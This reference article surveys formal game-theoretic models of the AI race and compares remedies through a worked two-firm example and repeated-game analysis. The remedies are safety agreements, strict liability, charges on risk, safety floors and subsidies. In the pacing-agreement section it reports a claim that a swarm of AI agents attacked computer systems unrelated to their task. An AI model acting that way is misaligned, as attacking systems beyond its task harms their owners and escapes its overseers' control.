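# Safety agreements, liability, taxes, mandates and subsidies in formal models of the AI race

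## What a race model contains and what a remedy has to correct

A race model is a game-theoretic model in which rival developers choose how fast and how carefully to work, and finishing early raises the chance of winning a prize. Economists began building such models around 1980 to study firms competing for a patent. Models of the AI race add the risk that haste can cause a disaster that harms others besides the firm responsible. A firm in such a race may skip precautions it would have taken if it were working alone. Proposed remedies include safety agreements among the firms, strict liability for harm, charges on risky training, minimum safety standards and subsidies for safety work. Whether any of them works depends heavily on the details of the race.

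### The parts of a race

The players are usually companies, sometimes states, and each picks a speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures speed by the share of a lab's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) that goes into research on stronger models. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can choose any speed from a full pause to the maximum, and can change it at any time.

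Precaution is anything a developer does that lowers the chance of disaster but uses money, compute or time. Going slowly can count as precaution. In both of these models, safety improves as time passes, so a firm that takes longer to reach a given level of capability is better prepared when it gets there.

A race model also has a prize, typically commercial leadership, and a rule for who gets it. Under the harshest rule, the front-runner always wins. Under Gan's softer rule, a head start only improves a lab's odds, since customers can still switch to a latecomer. Models also differ in how disaster can arise. In some, only the winner's system can go wrong, while in Gan's, every lab adds to the danger throughout the race.

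For judging remedies, the most important feature of a race model is who bears the loss from a catastrophe. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, it ends both firms' profits. Neither model counts losses to people outside the race. Fudenberg and Koh remark that firms that cared about these losses would find it easier to hold back.

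The last component of the model is what each developer can see of its rivals' progress. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the developers. For example, three developers may all prefer a slower race, but each may still lose by slowing down alone.

### The first formal AI race

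*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the starting point for this literature. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

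A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI ends in disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The zero payoff assumes that a disaster hits all the firms equally, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) states explicitly.

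Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by *εse*/*μ*. But the team also adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, the teams choose total safety.

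If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams have less need to take. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1. If every capability is public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second best matters. The leader sets *s* = Δ/*e*, the most caution it can take without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to undercut it.

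With enmity at its maximum and *μ* = 2, so that skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues show that adding teams always increases the danger in their model when capabilities are either wholly unknown or wholly public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams gamble with safety and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

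Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised by their finding about information. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. At maximum enmity, once skill matters enough, public knowledge is the most dangerous setting, because two teams that learn they are evenly matched will both abandon precautions. When enmity and the importance of skill (*μ*) are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), makes the practical lesson conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

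The finding that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race riskier has held up only in part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept most of the set-up, with two competing states, but let the weaker state sometimes win by luck. In their model, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly decides the race. Otherwise, learning that the gap between rivals is large lowers the risk more than learning that it is small raises it. Fudenberg and Koh's model also gives a reason against secrecy, since hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

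The 2013 model has a more basic limitation for judging remedies. It can represent firms taking too little care but not a remedy that demands too much, because the only drawback of precaution in the model is that it makes a team less likely to win the race. Without enmity between the teams, every team chooses total safety, which also maximises their combined payoff.

### Efficient precaution, and three reasons to fall short of it

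The missing trade-off is standard in the economics of accident law. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes *x* for spending on precaution, *p*(*x*) for the probability of an accident and *h* for the harm it causes. As *x* rises, *p*(*x*) falls by less and less. Efficient precaution is the *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. More generally, it is the level that maximises total benefit minus total cost, including harm to everyone. If the technology is useful, total cost also includes the loss from receiving it later.

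In a race the harm falls on several parties. Call the firm's own loss *a*, its rivals' loss *b* and the loss to everyone outside the race *d*. Efficient precaution stops where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm:

−*p*′(*x*) (*a* + *b* + *d*) = 1,

where *p*′(*x*) is the change in the chance of disaster per extra dollar, a negative number. A racing firm stops sooner, where

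−*p*′(*x*) *a* = 1 + *k*.

A developer counts only its own loss. For each dollar it spends on extra care, it counts a cost of one dollar plus *k*, the value to it of the chances of winning that it gives up to rivals.

That *k* is the prize motive, the part of a firm's gain from speed that only takes winning chances from others. Gan calls it business stealing. A firm loses *k* by slowing down, but the group does not, because somebody wins the prize whatever the pace. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes close to isolating this motive. In its model, competition can push firms to deploy too early even where firms maximising their joint profit would have the same incentives as society. The motive can be strong. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing towards artificial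 general intelligence even though reaching it has negative expected value.

Harm to rivals, *b*, is the loss that one firm's disaster inflicts on the other firms in the race. If a disaster at any one of three equal labs would harm all three equally, each lab takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Outside harm, *d*, falls on people who never entered the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a small-scale example in the victims of AI-generated intimate imagery, who suffer harm that the developer does not. At catastrophic scale, *d* could plausibly far exceed everything else in the formula, which makes its absence from so many race models awkward. Gan acknowledges this omission. The paper's benchmark is the coordinated pace that maximises the labs' joint payoff, so Gan distinguishes it from a social optimum.

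These distortions multiply. Dividing one condition by the other shows that when the firm stops adding care, another dollar of it would still prevent (1 + *k*)(*a* + *b* + *d*)/*a* dollars of expected harm. If the firm bears a tenth of the total loss, and each dollar of care costs it another dollar in lost winning chances, the figure is 20. Removing the prize motive alone would lower it to 10, and making the firm pay for all harm would alone lower it to 2. The share of the gap attributed to each distortion therefore depends on which one a policy removes first, and so does any claim that one of them "explains" most of a race.

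### Five remedies

In a safety agreement, firms promise one another to keep to a certain speed or level of precaution. A court may enforce the promise, but much of the theory concerns self-enforcing agreements, which each party keeps because breaking them would leave it worse off. Outsiders rarely take part in the bargaining. Shavell notes that when industrial pollution has many victims, they have trouble coming together to bargain.

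Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, the more common rule, an injurer pays only if its care fell below a standard that a court sets. A firm that expects to pay full damages under strict liability has its own reason to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, so no official has to work out the best *x*. This incentive is too weak when the firm is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages, because damages it cannot pay do not deter it.

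A Pigouvian charge is a payment per unit of risky activity, set to make the developer face the cost it imposes on others. Fullerton (2001) gives the textbook version, a tax on the pollutant itself at a rate equal to the damage that one more unit does. For AI, the unit might be a training run or the compute that goes into one. A charge can make a firm face this cost even when the firm could not pay damages after an accident. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 could never pay for a $1 million accident, but if the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the firm can pay the expected harm of $10,000 in advance.

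A safety floor legally requires a firm to take a minimum level of the precautions the rule names, at its own expense. A safety subsidy pays the firm for taking precautions, or covers part of their cost. It can encourage the same behaviour as a charge on risk but leaves the firm richer than the charge would, so it may keep a firm in the race that the charge would have driven out.

| Remedy | Decision it acts on | When money changes hands | What an authority must observe |
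|---|---|---|---|
| Safety agreement | Speed or precaution, for all signatories together | Usually never | Nothing, if the firms can watch one another; otherwise whether they comply |
| Strict liability | Any choice that affects the harm | After a disaster | The harm, and who caused it |
| Pigouvian charge | The amount of risky activity | Before any disaster, from firm to state | The activity, and the harm to expect from it |
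| Safety floor | The precautions the rule names | Only as a fine for a breach | The precautions; to set the floor well, also their cost and effect |
| Safety subsidy | The precautions that qualify | Before any disaster, from state to firm | The safety work, and how much harm it prevents |

Shavell points out in his survey that an authority that knew everything could reach the efficient outcome with a floor, a charge or liability. The choice among them therefore depends on what the authority does not know. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2010) models a state that can tax how much a firm does but cannot see how carefully the firm does it. Under the tax alone, firms take no precautions. Liability induces some, but too few, because some injurers escape suit. The best combination in that model applies liability in full and sets the tax to cover only the expected harm that lawsuits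 miss. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), regulation, which sets a floor, goes wrong because the regulator knows too little about the risk.

None of these accident models includes a race, however. A crane operator who takes more care does not lose a prize to another operator as a result. If a racing firm must pay for all the harm it causes, its condition becomes −*p*′(*x*)(*a* + *b* + *d*) = 1 + *k*, but its prize motive is unchanged. Remedies from accident law therefore need to be tested again in a model that includes a race.

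A remedy succeeds if the equilibrium under it has efficient precaution. This standard applies both to a toy race with two firms and invented numbers and to a calibrated model like Gan's, and it is stricter than requiring that the risk go down. A precaution floor set too high fails this standard, and so does an agreement that maximizes the firms' joint payoff but ignores losses to outsiders. Some models also have more than one equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria at intermediate levels of hazard. In such cases, a remedy can make efficient precaution an equilibrium without ensuring that firms reach it.

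## A small numerical race with each remedy applied

The race below and its numbers were invented for this reference so that all five remedies could be applied to the same two competitors.

The two firms compete for a prize. Each chooses, once and at the same moment, a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (every precaution available). Firm *i*, whose rival is firm *j*, expects to earn

*V*[1/2 + *k*(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)] − *qL* − *cs*ᵢ²/2,

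and the chance of a disaster is

*q* = *q*₀ − *m*(*s*₁ + *s*₂).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | The prize | 100 |
| *k* | Chance of winning that a firm gives up per unit of precaution | 0.1 |
| *L* | What a disaster costs each firm | 150 |
| *H* | What a disaster costs everyone outside the race | 250 |
| *c* | How steeply the cost of precaution rises | 50 |
| *q*₀ | Chance of disaster if neither firm takes precautions | 0.20 |
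| *m* | Fall in that chance per unit of precaution | 0.08 |

The money can be read as billions of dollars, though multiplying all of it by the same factor would change no firm's choice.

The first term in the firm's earnings is its expected share of the prize. Equally careful firms are equally likely to win, and a firm that takes 0.1 less precaution than its rival raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar effect among real developers, where one that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. The second term is the firm's own expected loss from a disaster at either firm. The last term is the cost of precaution, and each further increase in precaution costs more. Going from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.25, while going from 0.9 to 1 costs 4.75.

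### The race with no remedy

Suppose a firm considers taking slightly more precaution. Per unit, this lowers its own expected loss by *mL* = 12 and its expected prize by *kV* = 10, and it costs *cs*. The firm stops where 12 = 10 + 50*s*, so it chooses

*s* = (*mL* − *kV*)/*c* = 0.04.

The rival's choice appears nowhere in this calculation. Each firm does best at 0.04 whatever the other does, and this is the only equilibrium.

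The chance of disaster is then 19.4%, barely below the 20% it would be with no precautions. Each firm still expects to earn 20.9, but outsiders expect to lose 48.4, so the race as a whole is worth −6.6. Both firms expect to gain from the race, even though everyone together would be better off if neither had started.

To find efficient precaution, add up the benefits and costs of everyone:

*V* − *q*(2*L* + *H*) − *c*(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/2.

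The prize appears once, because one of the firms always wins it, and *k* drops out. A unit of precaution now prevents *m*(2*L* + *H*) = 44 of expected harm, so precaution should rise until its marginal cost, 50*s*, equals 44, at *s* = 0.88. The chance of disaster falls to 5.9% and total welfare rises to 28.7. Efficient precaution is below 1 because further precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents.

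### What the gap consists of

A racing firm acts as though a unit of precaution were worth 2, when it is worth 44. The missing 42 has three parts:

- the prize motive, *kV* = 10
- harm to the rival, *mL* = 12
- outside harm, *mH* = 20

Divided by *c*, these account for 0.20, 0.24 and 0.40 of the missing 0.84 in precaution.

In the general formula for a racing firm's precaution, which measures the value of the next dollar of care, the distortions multiply. The formula holds here too: at *s* = 0.04, one more dollar of care would prevent 22 dollars of harm. But the distortions add when measured by their effect on the level of precaution, because the chance of disaster falls linearly with precaution and the cost of each further unit rises linearly. The prize motive therefore explains 24% of the gap in precaution whichever distortion a policy removes first. This result is specific to the example.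 In Gan's calibrated race, the share explained by the prize depends heavily on the order of removal.

Welfare falls short of its maximum by 50 times the square of each firm's shortfall in precaution, so halving the shortfall removes three quarters of the loss. A remedy that slightly misses the efficient level is therefore nearly as good as one that reaches it.

### An agreement between the firms

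If the two firms could bind themselves to a common level of precaution, they would choose the one that maximises their joint profit. A unit of precaution saves them a combined 2*mL* = 24, and neither gains an advantage over the other, so they choose 24/50 = 0.48. The chance of disaster falls to 12.3%, and each firm's profit rises from 20.9 to 25.8.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race to the bottom on safety, in which safety falls below both the social optimum and the level the companies themselves would prefer. The three levels 0.04, 0.48 and 0.88 fit that description. An agreement corrects only the shortfall from what the companies would prefer. It deals with the prize motive and with harm to the rival, because both matter to the firms making the agreement, but those firms have no reason to spend anything to prevent the harm of 250 that a disaster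 would do to outsiders.

Each firm would gain by secretly breaking such an agreement. A firm that returned to 0.04 while its rival stayed at 0.48 would earn 30.6 instead of 25.8, and the rival would earn 16.1, less than in the open race. In a single round with no enforcement, both would cheat, so an agreement achieves 0.48 only if something makes the firms keep to it.

### Liability for all harm to others

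Strict liability requires knowing whose system caused the disaster, so the example splits the chance of disaster between the firms. Firm *i*'s system causes one with probability *q*₀/2 − *ms*ᵢ, and the two firms' probabilities sum to *q*. A firm whose system causes a disaster pays its rival 150 and outsiders 250. It also loses 150 itself, so it bears the full loss of 550.

In ordinary accident law that would be enough for efficient precaution. In the race, the firm counts the full 44 of harm that a unit of precaution prevents, but still subtracts the 10 that it would lose in winning chances. It chooses

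*s* = (44 − 10)/50 = 0.68.

The chance of disaster is 9.1% and total welfare is 26.7. Damages equal to harm do not remove the prize motive, even if courts measure the harm perfectly. To reach 0.88, a firm would have to pay 525 in all, which is the harm it does to others plus *kV*/*m* = 125.

Shavell generally opposes damages that exceed harm, since they make people too careful. His exceptions include injurers who often escape being sued and gains that society declines to count, such as the pleasure of destroying someone's property out of spite, though he notes that ignoring a person's satisfaction is hard to defend. The rationale for the extra 125 in the race is close to the second exception, but it doesn't require ignoring anyone's satisfaction. The gain from cutting corners is real, but the rival loses exactly as much, so the two cancel in the total.

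This result depends entirely on the race having a prize for speed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews models of accidents that hurt third parties. In the simplest models, competition does not push care below the efficient level once firms are liable. It can do so when moving first brings an advantage and safety work pays less than other investments. The term *k* adds such an advantage to the example. Insurance alone would not help either. Trout notes that a premium that exactly matches a firm's risk leaves the firm with the same trade-off as before, so an insured firm would also choose 0.68.

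A remedy could instead change how the prize is divided. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that private liability leaves a winner-takes-all contest intact and proposes sharing the prize alongside liability. If the two firms here had to split the prize equally whoever won, *kV* would vanish, and damages of 400 would be enough to reach 0.88. If they shared the prize without liability, each firm would choose only 12/50 = 0.24.

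The result of 0.68 also depends on the court being able to tell whose system failed. If it cannot, and divides the whole loss evenly, each firm bears 275 after any disaster. A unit of precaution is then worth 22 − 10 = 12 to the firm, and precaution falls to 0.24. Shavell finds the same weakness wherever several injurers act independently and their shares of the damages add up to the harm, because no injurer then bears all of it.

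Liability comes closer to the efficient level than the agreement does in this example, but only because outside harm is large. The agreement falls short of that level by *mH*/*c* and liability by *kV*/*c*. If a disaster's harm to outsiders were below 125, the agreement would come closer. It would also come closer if the contest were fiercer. With *k* = 0.3, liability would yield only 0.28, while the agreement would still yield 0.48.

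The two remedies work well together. If the firms are liable for outside harm and can agree on precaution, their joint profit equals total welfare, and they choose 0.88. Liability for outside harm without the agreement would give only 0.44. Shavell makes the same observation about injurers in general. When they act in concert and pay for all the harm, they face the same problem as society, and it no longer matters how a court divides the blame between them. Firms would still be tempted to cheat, because one that broke the combined agreement would gain 4.8, the same as from breaking the agreement at 0.48.

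### Charges, subsidies and a floor

A subsidy of 42 per unit of precaution closes the gap by raising the firm's value for each unit from 2 to 44, so the firm chooses 0.88. A charge of 42 for each unit of precaution a firm leaves out has the same effect, because avoiding the charge is worth as much to the firm as receiving the subsidy.

The rate matters more than the choice of instrument. The textbook rule sets the charge equal to the expected harm to others, which here is *m*(*L* + *H*) = 32. That charge would lead to 0.68, as damages of 400 do. The charge used here reaches the efficient level only because it includes another 10 for the prize motive.

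This weakens Shavell's argument for charges over floors, which is that the state needs to know only the expected harm and not what precautions cost. In the race, an authority setting the charge must also know *kV*, so it must estimate how much a firm expects to gain by being less careful than its rival. To set the floor at *m*(2*L* + *H*)/*c* = 0.88, it must know *c* but not *k* or *V*. It is far from obvious whether an authority could better estimate *c* or *kV* for a real AI developer.

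A floor at 0.88 works because both firms would like to go lower but are not allowed to. Each earns 21.8 under it, slightly more than in the open race, so both would accept this efficient floor over having no rule. They would much prefer a floor at 0.48.

| Remedy | Precaution | Chance of disaster | Total welfare | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 19.4% | −6.6 | 20.9 |
| Agreement on joint profit | 0.48 | 12.3% | 20.7 | 25.8 |
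| Liability, damages of 400 | 0.68 | 9.1% | 26.7 | 13.4 |
| Liability, damages of 525 | 0.88 | 5.9% | 28.7 | 10.7 |
| Charge of 42 per unit left out | 0.88 | 5.9% | 28.7 | 16.7 |
| Subsidy of 42 per unit taken | 0.88 | 5.9% | 28.7 | 58.7 |
| Floor at 0.88 | 0.88 | 5.9% | 28.7 | 21.8 |
| Agreement, with liability for outside harm | 0.88 | 5.9% | 28.7 | 14.4 |

Profits are net of damages, charges and subsidies, and the state keeps the extra 125 in the fourth row. These payments are transfers between parties, so they cancel out in total welfare.

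Each firm's profit is exactly 42 higher under the subsidy than under the charge. The subsidy would cost the state 73.9 in all, about three quarters of the prize, while the charge would bring in 10.1. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models an AI provider and the firms that build on its system, also notes that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but that the regulator has to find the money. If raising public money has costs of its own, the subsidy is worse than the charge. The state could reduce the bill by paying only for precaution above some baseline. That would not affect either firm's choice, since the next unit of precaution would still earn 42.

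### What the example leaves out

The last column of the table does not affect behaviour here because the number of firms is fixed, but in reality it would. A firm that could earn 18 elsewhere would stay in the race under the floor and leave it under the charge, while the subsidy might attract newcomers. Shavell shows that firms which owe nothing once they meet a standard engage in too much of a risky activity, because they do not pay for the harm that remains. Under the floor, that remaining harm to outsiders is 14.8. Having fewer firms may or may not be better. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that welfare can rise in some environments when firms consolidate, and in some when a cautious public developer enters.

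The firms in the example also choose only their level of precaution, whereas real developers can respond to a rule about precaution by changing their speed. In Gan's model, labs required to devote more of their compute to safety offset part of the benefit by racing faster. With a similar response here, a precaution floor of 0.88 could leave the chance of disaster well above 5.9%. The firms also can't react to each other over time, unlike those in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's restraint today can depend on how its rival will respond tomorrow.

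The floor, the charge and the subsidy all depend on another simplification, that the authority sees *s* perfectly. If the authority can't see some precautions, firms will neglect those and satisfy the rule with the visible ones. Strict liability would still give firms an incentive to take the hidden precautions, but in the race that incentive would be too weak, and the shortfall would equal the prize motive.

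The liability result assumes that a firm can pay 400 just after losing 150. A firm that could pay only 100 would choose precaution of 0.20. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* concludes that using both remedies is generally better than relying on either alone, and the example suggests why. With damages of 400, adding a floor of 0.60 would not affect a firm that can pay in full, but it would raise the precaution of a firm that can pay only 100 from 0.20 to 0.60.

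Finally, the example assumes that everyone agrees about *q*. Disagreement about *q*₀, the danger with no precautions, would not change any firm's precaution, because *q*₀ drops out of every condition above, but disagreement about *m*, the effect of precaution, would. Suppose the firms think *m* is 0.04 while the regulator thinks it is 0.08. Under damages of 400, the firms choose 0.24, because their expected liability depends on their own estimate of the risk. They choose 0.76 under the charge of 42 and 0.88 under the floor. If the regulator is right, the floor is best and liability does badly. If the firms are right, efficient precaution is only 0.44, and liability comes closest to it.

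## A pacing agreement between two firms

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

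Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but limits on pace need other companies to join, and Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

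Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. A lab risks little by endorsing a slower pace, but it could lose its lead if it keeps to one. Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with these events and ask when profit-maximising firms would keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

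### Repeating the numerical race

In a single round of the numerical race, both firms would break an agreement at 0.48. Each firm's payoff is 25.76 if both keep the agreement, 30.60 if it alone cheats, and 20.92 if both cheat. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. The news site Axios applied the term to AI labs in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

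Suppose instead that the two firms run the same race every period, and that each sees afterwards what its rival did. They keep to 0.48 until one of them breaks the agreement, after which both choose 0.04 for good. This threat is known as a grim trigger. Let *δ* be the discount factor, the value today of one dollar of next period's profit. A firm that cheats gains 30.60 − 25.76 = 4.84 once. It then loses 25.76 − 20.92 = 4.84 in every later period, and those losses are worth 4.84*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. The agreement is self-enforcing if

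*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, which means *δ* ≥ 0.5.

The gain and the loss are equal because the cost of precaution is quadratic. Each is 25 times the square of 0.44, the distance between 0.04 and 0.48. Moderate changes in the prize or the cost of disaster leave the threshold at one half, but it rises when the race is so fierce that firms without an agreement take no precautions. With *k* = 0.3, a firm gains 14.40 by cheating and loses 5.76 a period from punishment, so *δ* must be at least 0.71.

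A less demanding agreement is easier to keep. An agreement at 0.26, halfway between racing and full cooperation, needs only *δ* ≥ 0.25. The efficient level of 0.88 needs *δ* ≥ 0.95. Very patient firms could sustain an agreement at that level, but they would have no reason to, since both earn more at 0.48.

Secrecy makes the condition stricter. If the rival takes *n* periods to notice, the cheat earns 30.60 for *n* periods and 20.92 from then on. Cheating does not pay if

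30.60(1 − *δ*ⁿ) + 20.92*δ*ⁿ ≤ 25.76, which means *δ*ⁿ ≥ 0.5.

At *δ* = 0.9, the agreement survives if cheating comes to light within six periods and fails if that takes seven.

The grim trigger's threat to race forever after a breach may also not be believable, because both firms would gain 4.84 a period by forgiving the breach. If they instead race for two periods and then return to the agreement, the condition becomes *δ* + *δ*² ≥ 1, or *δ* of at least about 0.62. A single period of racing would never be enough to deter a breach.

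The agreement can hold only if the firms don't know which round of the race will be the last. If both know that the tenth round is the last, nobody can punish cheating in the tenth, so both cheat there. Cheating in the ninth then has no further consequence, so both cheat there too, and so on back to the first round. The AI race may well have a last round. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence as the end of the game. Cooperation remains possible in its model because nobody knows which round will be the last.

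The calculation also assumes that firms survive a disaster and keep racing. Under the agreement, a disaster strikes about once every eight periods and costs each firm 150. If a disaster ended the race, each firm would also lose all its future profits, so even firms without an agreement would take more care.

### Racing a rising safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends everything for both firms. Each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, at a speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at a hazard rate (a probability per unit of time) that never falls as the firm gets further above the threshold and may jump as soon as the firm crosses it. Pausing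 does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay above the threshold until it rises to their level.

Until disaster strikes, a firm's flow of profit is

exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability), with *α* > *β* > 0.

Each firm's progress raises its own profit at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at rate *β*. If both advance together, each firm's profit grows in proportion to *α* − *β*. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*, which exceeds *α* − *β*. Development costs nothing, so fear of disaster is the only reason to slow down.

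Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing profile, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing profile. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other and on the threshold move at speed *g*, so they keep up with safety and run no risk. They pause if they are a little above the threshold, but race on if they are far above it, because waiting for safety would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed for too long. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses how far to run before it waits.

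To see when pacing pays, put two level firms on the threshold, each with a current profit of 1. If they pace, profit grows at *g*(*α* − *β*), and each firm is worth

*P* = 1/[*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)].

If they race and the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*, profit grows faster but may end at any moment, and each firm is worth

*R* = 1/[*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)].

Comparing the denominators shows that pacing is at least as good for both firms when

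*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. If the hazard rises with distance, the same comparison holds with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it actually is.

Below this cutoff, no agreement to pace can last. A firm that races alone pushes the frontier as far as two racing firms would, so it faces the same risk. It also earns at least as much as it would if both raced, because its rival is no faster than if it also raced. Racing therefore guarantees a firm at least *R* whatever its rival does, and the firm will not stay in an agreement worth less to it.

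A higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, determines whether the racing profile is an equilibrium. When a leader on the threshold faces a rival that will race no matter what, slowing to *g* for a moment gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α* and avoids the hazard *λ*. The rival's progress costs the leader *β* either way, so *β* does not affect the choice. If *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, the leader gains from slowing briefly even though its rival keeps racing.

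| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs, or at either | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | No | Yes |

The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)*β* apart. *β* measures how much a firm's progress takes from its rival, so it represents the prize motive here. A stronger prize motive widens the range in which firms may race even though both would earn more by pacing.

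One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations sets *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, firms discount profits at 30% a year and the cutoffs are hazards of 5% and 10% a year. The effective hazard is 9% a year, between the cutoffs, so pacing and racing are both equilibria. From a level start, pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of initial profit and racing is worth 0.345. The actual hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance, so the chance of disaster under racing is 33% after five years and 80% after ten.

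Even so, a firm can't reach the better equilibrium by slowing down alone. Suppose a firm with a small lead paces until its rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. It ends up with 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing from the start.

Faster safety progress, greater patience and a higher hazard all favour pacing. Safety research that lowers the hazard can therefore make pacing harder to sustain. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 6% a year, two level firms can pace and never have a disaster. If a new technique cuts the hazard above the threshold to 4%, they can no longer sustain pacing. If they then race, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 33%. A technique that raised *g* instead would make pacing easier to sustain.

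### What else firms might do

Both profiles depend only on the firms' current positions. Firms that also respond to past moves could use a grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. Patience still matters because *r* enters both values, but neither firm can take a quick gain before punishment, since each immediately sees the other speed up and responds at once. In the repeated numerical race, this would correspond to *n* = 0.

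Memory allows many other arrangements, so Fudenberg and Koh look for a limit on the danger in all of them. A firm can guarantee itself a certain payoff by pausing and relying on its rival's wish to survive. At an earlier point, the rival can pause in turn, knowing what the other firm can later guarantee itself, and so secure a better guarantee of its own. Repeating this step raises the guarantee towards a limit. Too much danger would push the firms' average profits below that limit, which cannot happen in equilibrium, so the cumulative hazard up to any date *t* is at most some number Λ(*t*). The probability of disaster by then is at most 1 − exp(−Λ(*t*)).

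The bound applies to firms that start level on the threshold, with *r* > *α* and *g* > 1/2, so it does not cover the illustration above, where *g* = 1/2. It is also only an upper limit, and the argument does not ensure that it is low.

Two firms can sometimes both earn more if they cooperate by taking turns at risky development instead of pacing. Fudenberg and Koh construct such an equilibrium for the case where a constant hazard lies between the cutoffs and *r* + *λ* < *α*. Firms that trust each other completely might prefer this arrangement to the safe pace, although it would protect everyone else less.

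### Hidden progress and deployment lags

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability at every moment, but real labs have unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Only deployment reveals the capability to the rival, earns profit and creates danger. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race unseen for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, it has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, and the rival will never close the gap if it can go no faster than the firm that broke the agreement.

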